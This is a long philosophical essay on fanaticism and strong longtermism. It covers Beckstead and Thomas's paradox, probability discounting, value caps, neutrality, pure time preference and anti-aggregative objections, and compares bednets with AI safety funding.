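If fanaticism seems absurd, the obvious response is to reject it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why this is difficult. On your deathbed, you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 99.9%. He then offers 100 years with probability 99.8%, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current value:

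| Trades | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 20,000 | 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 in a billion |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all 20,000 has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

The argument also works with other numbers. Suppose a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Then we can start from any certain benefit and reach any positive probability through a series of trades, each of which is an improvement. If each trade lowers the probability by 0.1%, it takes about 27,600 trades to reach one in a trillion. Suppose also that "better than" is *transitive*, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The last gamble is then better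 than the certain benefit, so fanaticism follows.

So anyone who rejects fanaticism must give up one of these two assumptions. Beckstead and Thomas call giving up the first *timidity*. A timid person sometimes refuses to accept a slightly smaller chance of winning a prize, however much larger the prize becomes. Giving up the second means accepting that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. If the first ticket is better than the last, the preferences form a cycle, and someone with them would pay to swap the last ticket for the first and then start trading again.

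In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) reaches a related result without assuming full transitivity. He argues that a general rejection of fanaticism conflicts with three principles: preferences are not cyclical, a minimal form of dominance holds, and for every outcome there is a better one and a worse one.

Timidity seems even less plausible when the benefit was unlikely from the start. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a machine has a 10% chance of switching on, and if it does, it saves 1,000 people. An upgrade lets it save 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the upgraded machine malfunctions and saves only 999. With the next upgrade, the figures are 100,000 and 998. Each upgrade makes the machine save ten times as many people if it works properly and at most one fewer if it malfunctions. After 1,000 upgrades, it saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people if it works properly and nobody if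 it malfunctions, so the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%. A timid view on which no number of extra lives can justify this drop implies that at least one upgrade was not an improvement.

In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is highly plausible compared with what we must accept to avoid it. Part of his case is that if one option is better than another, it seems that it should stay better when we multiply all the benefits of both by the same number. Suppose a non-fanatic would rather save 1,000 people for certain than take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number. If we divide all the benefits by 1,000, she would also prefer saving one person for certain to taking that chance. If we keep dividing, she would even prefer sparing someone a second of headache. So on her view, no prize at those odds can outweigh any certain benefit, however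 small.

But she does care about larger chances, so her attitude has to change somewhere in between. Harris explains in *Summary*, a short account of Wilkinson's paper, that at that point she must prefer a minuscule benefit to an astronomically large one because the minuscule benefit is very slightly more likely. She can avoid this only by choosing between large benefits differently from how she chooses between small ones. Ignoring small probabilities leads to the first problem, and capping value leads to the second.

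### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that we treat very small probabilities as zero, and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended this approach. Beckstead and Thomas object that the usual version depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose we ignore anything less likely than one in a million, and a lottery decides which one of two million patients will receive a life-saving drug. If we list the outcomes by patient, each has a probability of one in two million, so the rule ignores all of them even though somebody is certain to live.

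Beckstead and Thomas therefore construct a better version, *tail discounting*. Like Tarsney's test for dependence on extreme outcomes, it ranks an option's outcomes and ignores both ends of the ranking, up to the threshold probability, but it still uses the ends to break ties. Describing an outcome in more detail then makes no difference, because similar outcomes stay next to each other in the ranking.

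The remaining problem is the threshold itself. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one that falls just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by a few trillionths of a percent. Accepting gambles just above the threshold also still resembles fanaticism. With a threshold of 0.00001, a person would give up any certain benefit for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize. A lower threshold allows gambles with even smaller chances of success, while a higher one makes us ignore dangers that most people take seriously. A vague threshold might make the change in value less abrupt, as Beckstead and Thomas note, but it gives no clear answer in the cases near it.

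### Capping value

We can also avoid fanaticism by putting an upper limit on value, or on the *utility* we use to compare gambles. Each extra life then adds less than the one before. Once the devil's prize is close to the limit, making it ten times larger adds almost nothing, so we can refuse the next trade without ignoring any probability.

Milder aversion to risk isn't enough. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, for example, lets a cautious person give extra weight to bad outcomes. Such a person might treat a probability *p* of winning a prize as if it were *p*², which turns one in a trillion into one in 10²⁴. But if the value of prizes has no limit, a prize can still be large enough to make up for this reduction.

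A cap weakens the case for longtermism only if it is fairly low. Suppose no future, however populous, can be worth more than saving C lives today. Then C replaces the number of future lives in the formula for the benefit ratio. For the long-term benefit to at least match the short-term one, C must be at least 25 billion for AI safety and 8 × 10¹⁶ for asteroid detection. If C is a trillion, AI safety can still reach a ratio of 40. So a cap could exclude the improbable benefits that depend on space settlement and still leave most of Greaves and MacAskill's case for AI safety.

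However, any cap produces strange results near the limit. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that ten billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to it, and compare two bets on a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The extra happy years in bet B are then worth less than one second of misery, so bet A is better. The odds here are even, so distrust of tiny probabilities can't explain the result. A matching limit on how bad things can get seems even harder to accept, because extra years of suffering don't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of suffering.

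How close the world is to the limit also depends on people we can't affect. Suppose the value of history is x/(x + K), where x is the number of good lives it contains and K is 25 billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates with 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety has a ratio of about 1 if x counts only people born from now on. If x also counts the roughly 100 billion people born so far, the ratio rises to about 5, because past lives reduce the value of a small certain benefit more than that of a very large one. A donor choosing between bednets and AI safety might then have to find out how many people in ancient Egypt had good lives.

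She could instead use her uncertain beliefs about Egypt. But then, Wilkinson argues, she may be unable to prefer an option while she is unsure of the answer to the historical question, even if she knows she would prefer that option whatever the answer is. Wilkinson's later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends the argument from distant events against objections by the philosophers Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

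A cap on value doesn't rule out every long shot either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report a long and happy past but can't be completely sure that nobody falsified the records. If the records are true, the world is already so near the cap that a benefit for all ten billion inhabitants might count for no more than helping one person in an ordinary world. If the records are false, benefits count fully. Given a one-in-a-million chance of falsification, it would then be better to help two million people only if the records are false than to help everyone if they are true.

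### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

In a separate 2020 paper, Tarsney proposed a rule that needs neither a threshold nor a cap. It requires us only to reject options that are *stochastically dominated*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. Considered alone, the one-in-a-trillion gamble doesn't dominate saving a thousand people, because it is much less likely to save anyone. But an altruist cares about the total value in the world, and she is very unsure what that total will be apart from her choice.

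This background uncertainty can make the gamble dominant. Saving a thousand people raises total value to any given level only if the rest of the world falls short of that level by no more than a thousand lives, which is very unlikely when the total is so uncertain. The gamble does so if it pays off and the shortfall is no more than a quintillion lives.

For a simple example, suppose the chance that the background total lies more than x lives from its middle value is e^(−x/b), where *b* measures our uncertainty. A chance *p* of saving V lives then dominates saving a smaller number *s* for certain if

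*p* × (1 − e^(−V/b)) ≥ 1 − e^(−s/b).

When V is much larger than *b*, and *b* is much larger than *s*, this means that *b* must be at least about *s*/*p*. For the gamble on a quintillion lives, that is about 10¹⁵ lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, *b* must be at least about 25 billion for AI safety to dominate bednets, and about 8 × 10¹⁶ for asteroid detection to do so.

These results assume that the background total has a substantial chance of being extremely low or high. If the total instead follows a normal distribution, such extremes are much rarer and the gamble never dominates, because the certain rescue protects better against the very worst totals. Like a cap, the approach also makes our choices depend on what happens in distant places and what happened in the past.

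The rule also doesn't reliably protect Pascal from the mugger. At 20,000 days per life, it requires him to hand over his wallet once *b* reaches about 500 billion lives. In this example, anyone who shared Pascal's credence and was uncertain enough for the rule to require asteroid detection over bednets would also have to pay the mugger. Below that level of uncertainty, the rule permits either paying or refusing, and AI safety could still dominate bednets.

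### Single gifts and their sum

Petra Kosonen argues that longtermism can survive the discounting of small probabilities, according to a *Summary* of her paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*. One reason to doubt that discounting defeats it is that the size of a probability depends on whose action we evaluate. If $1 billion for AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 and each dollar contributes equally, a $10,000 gift lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. (The 2021 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper says $10 billion at this point, but that would make the gift's effect 1 in 100 billion. The $1 billion from their earlier estimate gives the result they state.)

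Suppose each donor ignores any chance of making a difference that is smaller than one in a billion. If 100,000 people each have $10,000, they will all buy bednets rather than fund AI safety, and together they will save 250,000 lives. A foundation with the same threshold and the whole $1 billion would compare those lives with a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 10¹⁴, and would fund AI safety. The total money and its effects are the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why it should matter how many donors hold it.

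Greaves and MacAskill accept that the probabilities may be too small to guide individuals' decisions, but not society's. Everyday precautions also offer very small probabilities of large benefits. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive reduces the risk of death by about one in a billion. Someone who went without a seat belt on 50,000 such drives would increase their total risk of death by about 1 in 20,000. They suspect that our intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable, and trust their judgement about the societal case more.

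A donor could keep the threshold but apply it to everything she will give in her lifetime. With a threshold of one in a billion, giving to AI safety becomes acceptable once her gifts add up to $100,000. This helps a donor who gives $10,000 a year for ten years, but not one who can give only once. Applying the threshold to everyone who might give would help both, but then someone has to decide who belongs to the group. A donor also doesn't control what the others do. If they all buy bednets, her own gift still has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of making a difference.

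Considering many people's gambles together doesn't make every long shot acceptable. The small chances that individual gifts to AI safety will make a difference add up if each dollar contributes equally. But if a million people met Bostrom's mugger, their chances of getting what he promised would mostly not add up, because either the powers he claims exist or they don't.

We could also apply the threshold to the probability of each outcome for the world, rather than to the probability that a donor makes a difference. Tail discounting, as Beckstead and Thomas define it, works this way. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, an AI catastrophe has a probability of 0.1%, far above a threshold of one in a billion, so we can't ignore it. A gift that lowers that probability by 1 in 10 billion therefore counts in full. This rule seems better for an altruist, for the reason Greaves and MacAskill give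 when discussing ambiguity. It also gives the same answer however we divide the money.

But the rule then allows Balfour's mugging. The pint lowers the chance of extinction by only one in a quadrillion, but extinction itself is likely enough to count. The rule still blocks Bostrom's mugger, because the outcome he promises is too improbable. To reject Balfour's mugger, we would have to dispute the probability he relies on or accept that small donors should ignore the effects of their gifts.

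### Infinite value

Accepting fanaticism also leads to problems. The *St Petersburg gamble* has the same structure as the earlier example of futures with 2ⁿ lives: it yields 2ⁿ units of value with probability 1/2ⁿ, so its expected value is infinite. Every possible prize is finite, so the unplayed gamble is better than any result it could produce. If two people each hold one, either would, after playing, swap her winnings, whatever they were, for the other's unplayed gamble, though neither gamble was better at the start. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical view either leads to a problem of this kind or violates an even more plausible principle, that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

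Infinite prizes cause further trouble. For any certain finite benefit and any probability *p* above zero, a fanatic prefers some finite prize with probability *p*. An infinite prize is better than that finite one, so she should also prefer an infinite prize with probability *p*. With slightly stronger assumptions, any increase in the chance of an infinite prize is better than any finite benefit.

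The benefit ratio then stops being useful. Suppose a donor thinks there is a one-in-10³⁰ chance that our descendants will find a way to create infinite value. If AI safety work makes them more likely to survive and do so, its expected benefit is infinite, whether she otherwise expects 10¹⁴ future lives or 10⁴⁵. If bednets also raise that chance slightly by saving children from malaria, their expected benefit is infinite too. Dividing one infinite benefit by the other gives no answer, so she has to ask which option raises the chance of infinite value more, and she may have no idea.

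Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this might change our priorities less than it seems. Our descendants can pursue infinite value only if they survive and flourish, so the best way to improve a finite future may also be the best way to reach an infinite one. But our reasons would still change, since the main reason to prevent climate change would be to preserve the chance that someone later achieves infinite value, and the suffering climate change causes would barely count. The two aims could also conflict. If a future society were almost certain that infinite value was impossible, fanaticism would still require it to spend nearly everything on looking for infinite value, even if it could build a utopia instead.

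Someone who finds fanaticism implausible may still have to act on it. Suppose she has 99% credence in a view that caps value and 1% in total utilitarianism, which doesn't. One popular approach to moral uncertainty is to maximise expected utility, as with any other uncertainty. If she does this and also respects every preference shared by all the views she takes seriously, her utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The sum of a capped function and an uncapped one is uncapped, however small the uncapped one's weight, so she must be a fanatic too.

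She could reject that approach to moral uncertainty. One alternative is to follow whichever view she finds most probable, but then someone with 51% credence in a cap and 49% in total utilitarianism would ignore total utilitarianism.

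## Moral assumptions and the step from value to duty

So far, every future life has counted fully toward the benefit ratio, no matter who lives it or when. This follows from total utilitarianism, which many moral philosophers reject. Greaves and MacAskill think their conclusion holds under most plausible changes to the theory of value, and that it also applies to what we ought to do.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" argues that aversion to risk strengthens its conclusion, because the paper's examples all reduce the risk of a catastrophe. It argues much the same about giving extra weight to people who are badly off. But giving no weight to lives that never begin, or less weight to lives that begin later, can remove most or all of the far-future benefit.

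### Lives that never begin

On *person-affecting* views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out, later generations never exist, so their absence is not bad for anyone. Preventing extinction therefore has no far-future benefit, whether we expect 10¹⁴ future lives or 10²⁴. The deaths of people alive at the time still count, but on Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, $100 spent on AI safety saves only about 0.008 lives among the eight billion people alive today, a third of what the same amount spent on bednets would save.

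"The Case for Strong Longtermism" relies on AI for this reason. A huge population could still live under a hostile AI system or an AI-backed dictator, so preventing such rule would improve future lives instead of creating them. This work would remain valuable even if the average future life were bad, whereas preventing extinction would then do harm.

Greaves and MacAskill don't estimate what fraction of AI catastrophes would leave a large population, so their ratio of 4,000 at 10¹⁴ future lives can't be applied directly. Suppose that a tenth would, and that lives in those futures would be half as good as otherwise. The ratio is then 4,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 200. Bednets would do more expected good only if the product of the two fractions were below 1 in 4,000. But most of the inhabitants might be AI systems, whose lives count only if they have moral status.

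The *non-identity problem* threatens this reply. A policy that changes the course of history also changes who meets whom and which children they have. Within a few generations, the people living under an AI dictatorship would be different people from those who would have lived in freedom. If their lives are worth living, the dictatorship has not made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

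Whether this blocks the reply depends on the kind of person-affecting view. Suppose the dictatorship would contain 10 billion people with a well-being of 2 each, and the free future 15 billion different people with a well-being of 8 each. *Narrow* views treat the two futures as incomparable because their populations differ. *Wide* views typically match each person in the smaller population with one in the larger and compare their well-being. The free future is then better by 6 units for each of the 10 billion pairs, and the 5 billion unmatched people make no difference.

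Greaves and MacAskill reject narrow views as implausible because such views make so many outcomes incomparable. This seems right, since on a narrow view a future of mild misery is not worse than one in which different people flourish. But someone who accepts a narrow view has no reason of this kind to prevent the dictatorship, except perhaps where it would create people whose lives are not worth living.

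### Neutrality about extra lives

Another way to leave out the unborn is the intuition of *neutrality*, which holds that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. It doesn't require the claim that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Kieran Setiya has used neutrality against longtermism, arguing that if extra lives don't improve the world by themselves, small risks of extinction no longer outweigh everything else.

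In *Neutrality about creating good lives*, a talk on the theme of her chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Steele (2022) argues that neutrality offers much less protection than this suggests. Neutrality has to mean that adding a person is *incommensurable* with adding nobody, so that neither outcome is better and they are not equally good. Suppose two people have well-being of 2 and 3, and we can add a third with either 4 or 5. If both additions were as good as adding nobody, they would be as good as each other. But adding the person with 5 is better, so the additions can't both be equal to adding nobody.

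Incommensurability spreads to changes that do affect existing people. Steele takes this example from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz:

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | does not exist |

Outcomes D and E are incommensurable, since E only adds a person. F seems better than E, because it has more total well-being and more equality. If D were better than F, D would also be better than E, which neutrality denies. So F is not worse than D, even though the second person has lost a unit. Similarly, E is not better than G, even though the second person has gained a unit. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

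This undermines the use of neutrality to defend bednets. Suppose a net saves a girl who later has a daughter, and both have good lives. In an imaginary alternative, the girl dies, but one extra person has a life so wonderful that total well-being is higher. If we compare equal-sized populations by their totals, this alternative is better than buying the net. But by neutrality, it isn't better than wasting the money, since it only adds a person. So buying the net can't be better than wasting the money.

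Neutrality therefore makes both sides hard to compare as soon as an action changes how many people will exist, rather than setting the ratio to zero and leaving the benchmark unchanged. Steele finds the loss of gains even more disturbing than the offsetting of harms, because neutrality plausibly implies that world peace, with many good lives to follow, would be no better than human extinction. She concludes that critics should instead dispute whether ordinary decisions affect the far future as longtermists claim. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, also finds this approach more promising, because he finds that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone creates severe theoretical problems.

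### Pure time preference

*Pure time preference* gives well-being less weight just because it comes later. If 10⁸ people are born each year and we discount their lives at a yearly rate δ, the discounted number born after the first century is

10⁸ × e^(−100δ) / δ.

At 0.1% a year, this is about 9 × 10¹⁰, compared with 10¹⁴ undiscounted lives over a million years. We can leave the benchmark at 0.025 lives per $100, because nets save lives within a few years. The ratios become:

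| Yearly rate | Discounted far-future lives | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁴ | 4,000 | 0.8 |
| 0.01% | 10¹² | 40 | 0.008 |
| 0.1% | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 3.6 | 0.0007 |
| 1% | 3.7 × 10⁹ | 0.15 | 0.00003 |

Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate "near-essential" and say that even a modest positive rate would make their argument fail. The table supports this claim at 0.1%, where the ratio of 3.6 is too small to guarantee much, and supports it more clearly at 1%. But at 0.01%, AI safety is still 40 times as good as bednets.

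Rapid growth can also make up for some discounting. If a settled Solar System had 10¹⁷ births a year starting 10,000 years from now, the discounted number of lives would be about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ at an annual discount rate of 0.1%. The number would be practically zero if settlement took 100,000 years or the rate were 1%.

A constant yearly risk of extinction has the same effect in the formula as pure time preference, but for a different reason. Discounting for extinction risk gives future people less weight because they may never exist, a possibility already included in the expected number of lives. Pure time preference gives them less weight even if they are certain to exist. The two rates add up, so a 0.1% yearly risk and a 0.1% time preference together lower AI safety's ratio to about 1.6. Evidence that humanity is safe can lower our estimate of the risk, but it has no effect on a pure time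 preference.

The case against time preference seems strong. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener imagines a universe that freezes at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. The delay gives you no less reason to buy a present today for your partner's birthday "tomorrow". Riedener also calculates that at a discount rate of 0.01% a year, our interests count over 10⁴³ times as much as those of people in a million years. Greaves and MacAskill report a near-consensus among moral philosophers for a zero rate, but only 38% of the economists in a survey of discounting experts agreed.

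Someone might instead give more weight to people she has a relationship with. We have closer ties to people alive now, through kinship, trade or gratitude. But Riedener doubts that this is enough, because we still owe a lot to complete strangers. Suppose we gave people in the far future only as much weight as strangers on another continent. The ratio would hardly change for a donor choosing between AI safety and bednets, since the recipients of the nets are usually strangers to her too.

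### From the best option to what one ought to do

Even if AI safety is the best use of a donor's money, she may not be obliged to fund it. Many people believe in *side constraints*, such as the rule against killing, which limit what we may do for the sake of a good outcome. They also believe in *personal prerogatives*, which let us give our own interests and relationships extra weight. Greaves and MacAskill connect value with duty through a *stakes-sensitivity argument*:

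1. If a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side constraint applies and personal prerogatives are relatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all of these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose a near-best option.

Deontic strong longtermism follows if near-best options are also near-best for the far future and get most of their value from it. "Ought" here depends on the evidence available to the person deciding, as *ex ante* value does.

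The first premise is compatible with some absolute rules, such as that torture is always wrong or that parents may always save their own child. It is not compatible with Kant's view that one must not lie even to save a friend's life. In wartime, people also seem to lose ordinary prerogatives to enjoy luxuries, live with their families or avoid danger.

For the second premise, Greaves and MacAskill rely mainly on estimates of 10¹⁸ or 10²⁴ future lives. Even an estimate of 10¹⁴ would give a $10,000 gift to AI safety an expected benefit of 10,000 lives, compared with 2.5 if the money went to bednets. But the expected benefit of the AI safety gift comes from a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and it matters for the first premise whether such a benefit counts as high stakes.

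### Small claims and large numbers

Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, distinguishes two readings of the principle that high stakes override other considerations. If "high" means high enough to override them, the principle is true by definition, but we can't use it to work out which decisions it covers. If "high" means that a lot of value is at stake, Mogensen thinks the principle is false.

His counterexample comes from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for an hour. Suppose each viewer's annoyance is a millionth as bad as Jones's suffering. With a billion viewers, the total annoyance is a thousand times as bad as his suffering, yet many people think we should rescue him however many are watching. Neither a rule against harming viewers nor a prerogative of the rescuer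 explains this judgment, so the example also counts against the more careful 2021 version of the premise.

Mogensen uses a chain of comparisons to answer the objection that rescuing Jones is also the better outcome, in which case value and duty would agree. It is better to relieve many people of slightly milder pain than to relieve Jones, better still to relieve many more people of slightly milder pain than that, and so on until the harm is only the viewers' annoyance. If "better than" is transitive, sparing enough viewers is better than rescuing Jones.

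The same chain doesn't show that we *ought* to leave him, because duties need not be transitive. Mogensen cites a case in which a runaway train will kill five people. We could save them by diverting the train, which would kill one other person, or by pushing that person in front of it, which would leave her alive but with a life barely worth living. We ought to divert the train rather than let the five die, and we ought to let the five die rather than push her. But it isn't true that we ought to divert the train rather than push her, since pushing her is better for her and worse for nobody.

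Moral views limit the adding up of small claims in two main ways. On *non-aggregative* views, we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, however many people have weaker ones. On *partially aggregative* views, many weaker claims can together outweigh the strongest one if they are close enough to it in strength. For example, saving ten people from paralysis could take priority over saving one from death, but curing any number of headaches could not.

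Heikkinen argues in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (2022) that both forms of anti-aggregative view conflict with longtermism. Being brought into existence may be a benefit, but plausibly a smaller one than being freed from extreme poverty. Preventing extinction would then mean giving moderate benefits to a vast number of people instead of large benefits to fewer. Each future person's chance of benefiting is also tiny.

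*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) develops the point about chances with an example. Arthur can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, who each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying in the same AI catastrophe. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation.

We can compare their claims in two ways. One is to ask how each person's prospects change. A patient's chance of survival rises from almost nothing to almost 100%, while each citizen's rises by only 1 in 2 million. A partially aggregative view could still add up the citizens' claims if they were *relevant* to the patients' claims. Curran tests relevance by asking whether someone could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller harm to spare another person the larger one. A bystander must cross the road to help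 a choking child, despite a tiny risk of being hit by a car. So tiny risks of death seem irrelevant to near-certain death.

The other way is to look at how many people will die, whoever they turn out to be. If the citizens faced independent risks, Arthur could expect the research to prevent about 50 deaths, and their claims would outweigh the patients' claims. But here either all the citizens die in a catastrophe or none do, and the research reduces the probability of each of the 100 million possible deaths by only 1 in 2 million. Arthur can't tell the patients that others will probably die if he saves them, because almost certainly nobody will. Curran concludes that he must treat the patients on either approach.

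An objector could compare deaths with deaths first, find them relevant, and only then discount the claims for their low probability. Curran replies that this would forbid too much. A new flight path might save thousands of travellers time but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If we compared death with inconvenience before discounting for probability, we could never approve the route.

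Her argument supports bednets less clearly than it supports treating Arthur's patients. In GiveWell's Guinea example, nets protected 1,431 people and averted about 1.3 deaths, so each person's chance of dying fell by about 1 in 1,100. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the $1 billion AI programme lowers each person's risk by 1 in 100,000. A person's claim to a net is therefore about 90 times stronger than their claim to the AI programme, but far weaker than the claim of a patient who will die without treatment. Bednets do better if we count expected deaths, because $1 billion would reliably save about 250,000 people.

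Curran makes two exceptions. Leaving money in trust could benefit future people with high probability, and people who would otherwise be very badly off might have stronger claims. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she extends the challenge to contractualism, which asks what we can justify to each individual, and finds contractualism largely incompatible with longtermism.

### Voting, war and climate policy

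Greaves and MacAskill reply that such views would also rule out duties we clearly have. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other person, as could someone deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or reduce her carbon footprint. Yet people are obliged to act in at least some of these cases, and Greaves and MacAskill think the high stakes best explain why.

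Heikkinen answers that small benefits still count on partially aggregative views, but stronger claims defeat them. You may have a duty to vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die. This seems to answer the objection for voting, but it is less convincing for war or disaster prevention, where resources nearly always have some other use that would save somebody. Curran acknowledges that her view could rule out much present work against natural disasters, and that some readers will take this as a reason to reject limits on aggregation. She suspects that no moral theory can both protect the one person from the many and let us prepare for catastrophes.

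Greaves and MacAskill concede that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many *identified* people, and that this may be an important difference. Arthur's patients are identified, but people who need bednets mostly aren't, since nobody knows in advance which children the nets will save. The concession therefore matters more when funding the far future would take money from a hospital's patients than when it would take money from a bednet charity.

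They use climate policy to answer the non-identity problem, which Mogensen also uses against the step from value to duty. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any serious policy will change who those people are. If benefits to people whose identities depend on our choice could never create duties, concern for their welfare would give governments almost no duty to act on climate. The example shows that such benefits count for something, but not that they count as much as benefits to people who already exist. Whether they create a duty may therefore depend on how large the ratio of long-term to short-term expected value is.

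### Prerogatives and authenticity

Personal prerogatives are a weak defence for a donor who has already decided how much to give away, because moving $10,000 from bednets to AI safety costs her nothing extra. Choosing between two useful careers may require some sacrifice, but Greaves and MacAskill don't think it is large enough to excuse most people in rich countries.

They find it harder to say how much people should give in total. If the stakes are as high as they claim, the argument seems to imply that people should give nearly everything they have. They leave this to the existing debate about global poverty and say only that, even if there is a limit to the sacrifices morality can require, rich individuals and societies are nowhere near it. Governments may have less room to appeal to prerogatives than individuals do. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) suggest in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*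 that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

Riedener offers a different reason to favour people alive now. He imagines Leah, who teaches Zen but has never experienced the clarity of mind she praises. Her life is *inauthentic* because she promotes something whose value she doesn't really appreciate. In a million years, people may enjoy forms of art and friendship that we can't imagine. If we worked for their good, we would be promoting goods we can't appreciate, whereas we know what friendship and achievement mean to people today.

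His second reason concerns meaning. A sperm donor and the mother who raises the child both help bring about a good life, but doing so adds more meaning to the mother's own life because it expresses her care and values. Our influence on a life a million years from now would be even more accidental than the donor's.

Both reasons depend on the assumptions that a good life contains several objective goods, such as friendship, and that far-future lives will be radically different from ours. If only pleasure and suffering matter, we can fully appreciate what is at stake. Preventing a future of misery also seems less inauthentic than promoting unknown forms of art.

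It's also doubtful that these reasons are strong enough. Riedener's far future begins perhaps 10,000 years from now. At ten billion people per century, about 10¹² people would be born before then, so AI safety would have a ratio of 40 even if we ignored everyone born later. Riedener thinks we should do much more for the far future than we do now, and denies only that expected long-term benefits should nearly always determine what we do.

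### Could the numbers justify serious harm?

With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, lowering extinction risk by one in a billion is worth 100,000 lives in expectation, and with 10²⁴ it is worth 10¹⁵. If we judged only by expected value, it could be right to kill a thousand people or impose a dictatorship to achieve that reduction. The proof from the benefit ratio does not cover options that do net harm in the near future, so it leaves open whether such acts are right.

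Greaves and MacAskill use the guillotine and the French Revolution to discuss the charge that strong longtermism could justify atrocities. They answer first that rules against atrocities are absolute or nearly so, and that high expected value alone does not justify breaking them. Their second answer is that there is almost always a less harmful way to achieve similar long-term good, as there was in the case of the Reign of Terror.

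The first answer excludes harmful acts from the stakes-sensitivity argument, which applies only where no serious side constraint does. But it is harder to defend for someone who thinks that constraints can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. If it is permissible to kill one innocent person to save a million, an expected gain of 10¹⁵ lives is far above the threshold. Someone with this view could reply that the million must be people whom the killing would actually, or very probably, save. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10²⁴ people would then not meet the threshold, however large the expected benefit.

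That reply also raises a problem for the first premise. If small probabilities can't justify breaking a serious rule, we need to know why they can still override a minor prerogative or a patient's claim to treatment. Greaves and MacAskill can say that weaker considerations take less to override, but this doesn't settle how high the probability must be.

The second answer is plausible for most historical atrocities, but it can't show that a harmless alternative will always exist. It is more useful as a warning to anyone who thinks she has found an exception. The harm is certain, while the estimates that would justify it are often no better than guesses, so she should suspect an error in her calculation before concluding that no other option would work.

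## Strong longtermism as a reason for AI safety work

On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety work matches the cost-effectiveness of bednets if only about 25 billion lives are at stake, and almost a third of that number are alive today. So a donor may not need strong longtermism to justify funding it. Some supporters of the work think strong longtermism is the wrong reason to give, because the lives of people alive today are reason enough. They argue that longtermism makes a good case depend on premises many people reject, and makes AI safety look like a bet on tiny odds. Another objection is that longtermism doesn't help donors distinguish good projects from bad ones, because it would justify almost any reduction in risk.

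### The case from present lives

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander says arguments for AI safety don't need to start by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000, as they often do. He cites a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If the technology went wrong on that schedule, it could kill his readers and everyone they know. He thinks longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree about what to do.

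Neel Nanda, for example, works full time on reducing the risk from AI, although he is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and gives people in the distant future much less weight than people alive today. In *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* (2022), written soon after he joined the AI company Anthropic, he says that a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction within his lifetime is enough to justify this work. His own estimate is 10–20%. He adds that the moral arguments about future people may matter much more for someone who rejects even the 1%.

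Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% risk, with each $1 billion spent on AI safety removing 1% of it. If we count only the 8.2 billion people alive today, $100 then saves about 0.008 lives. That is about $12,200 a life, three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. At a risk of 5%, the median answer in the surveys they cite, $100 saves 0.41 lives, or one life per $244 or so. At that risk, AI safety does 16 times as much good per dollar as bednets, even if we ignore everyone not yet born.

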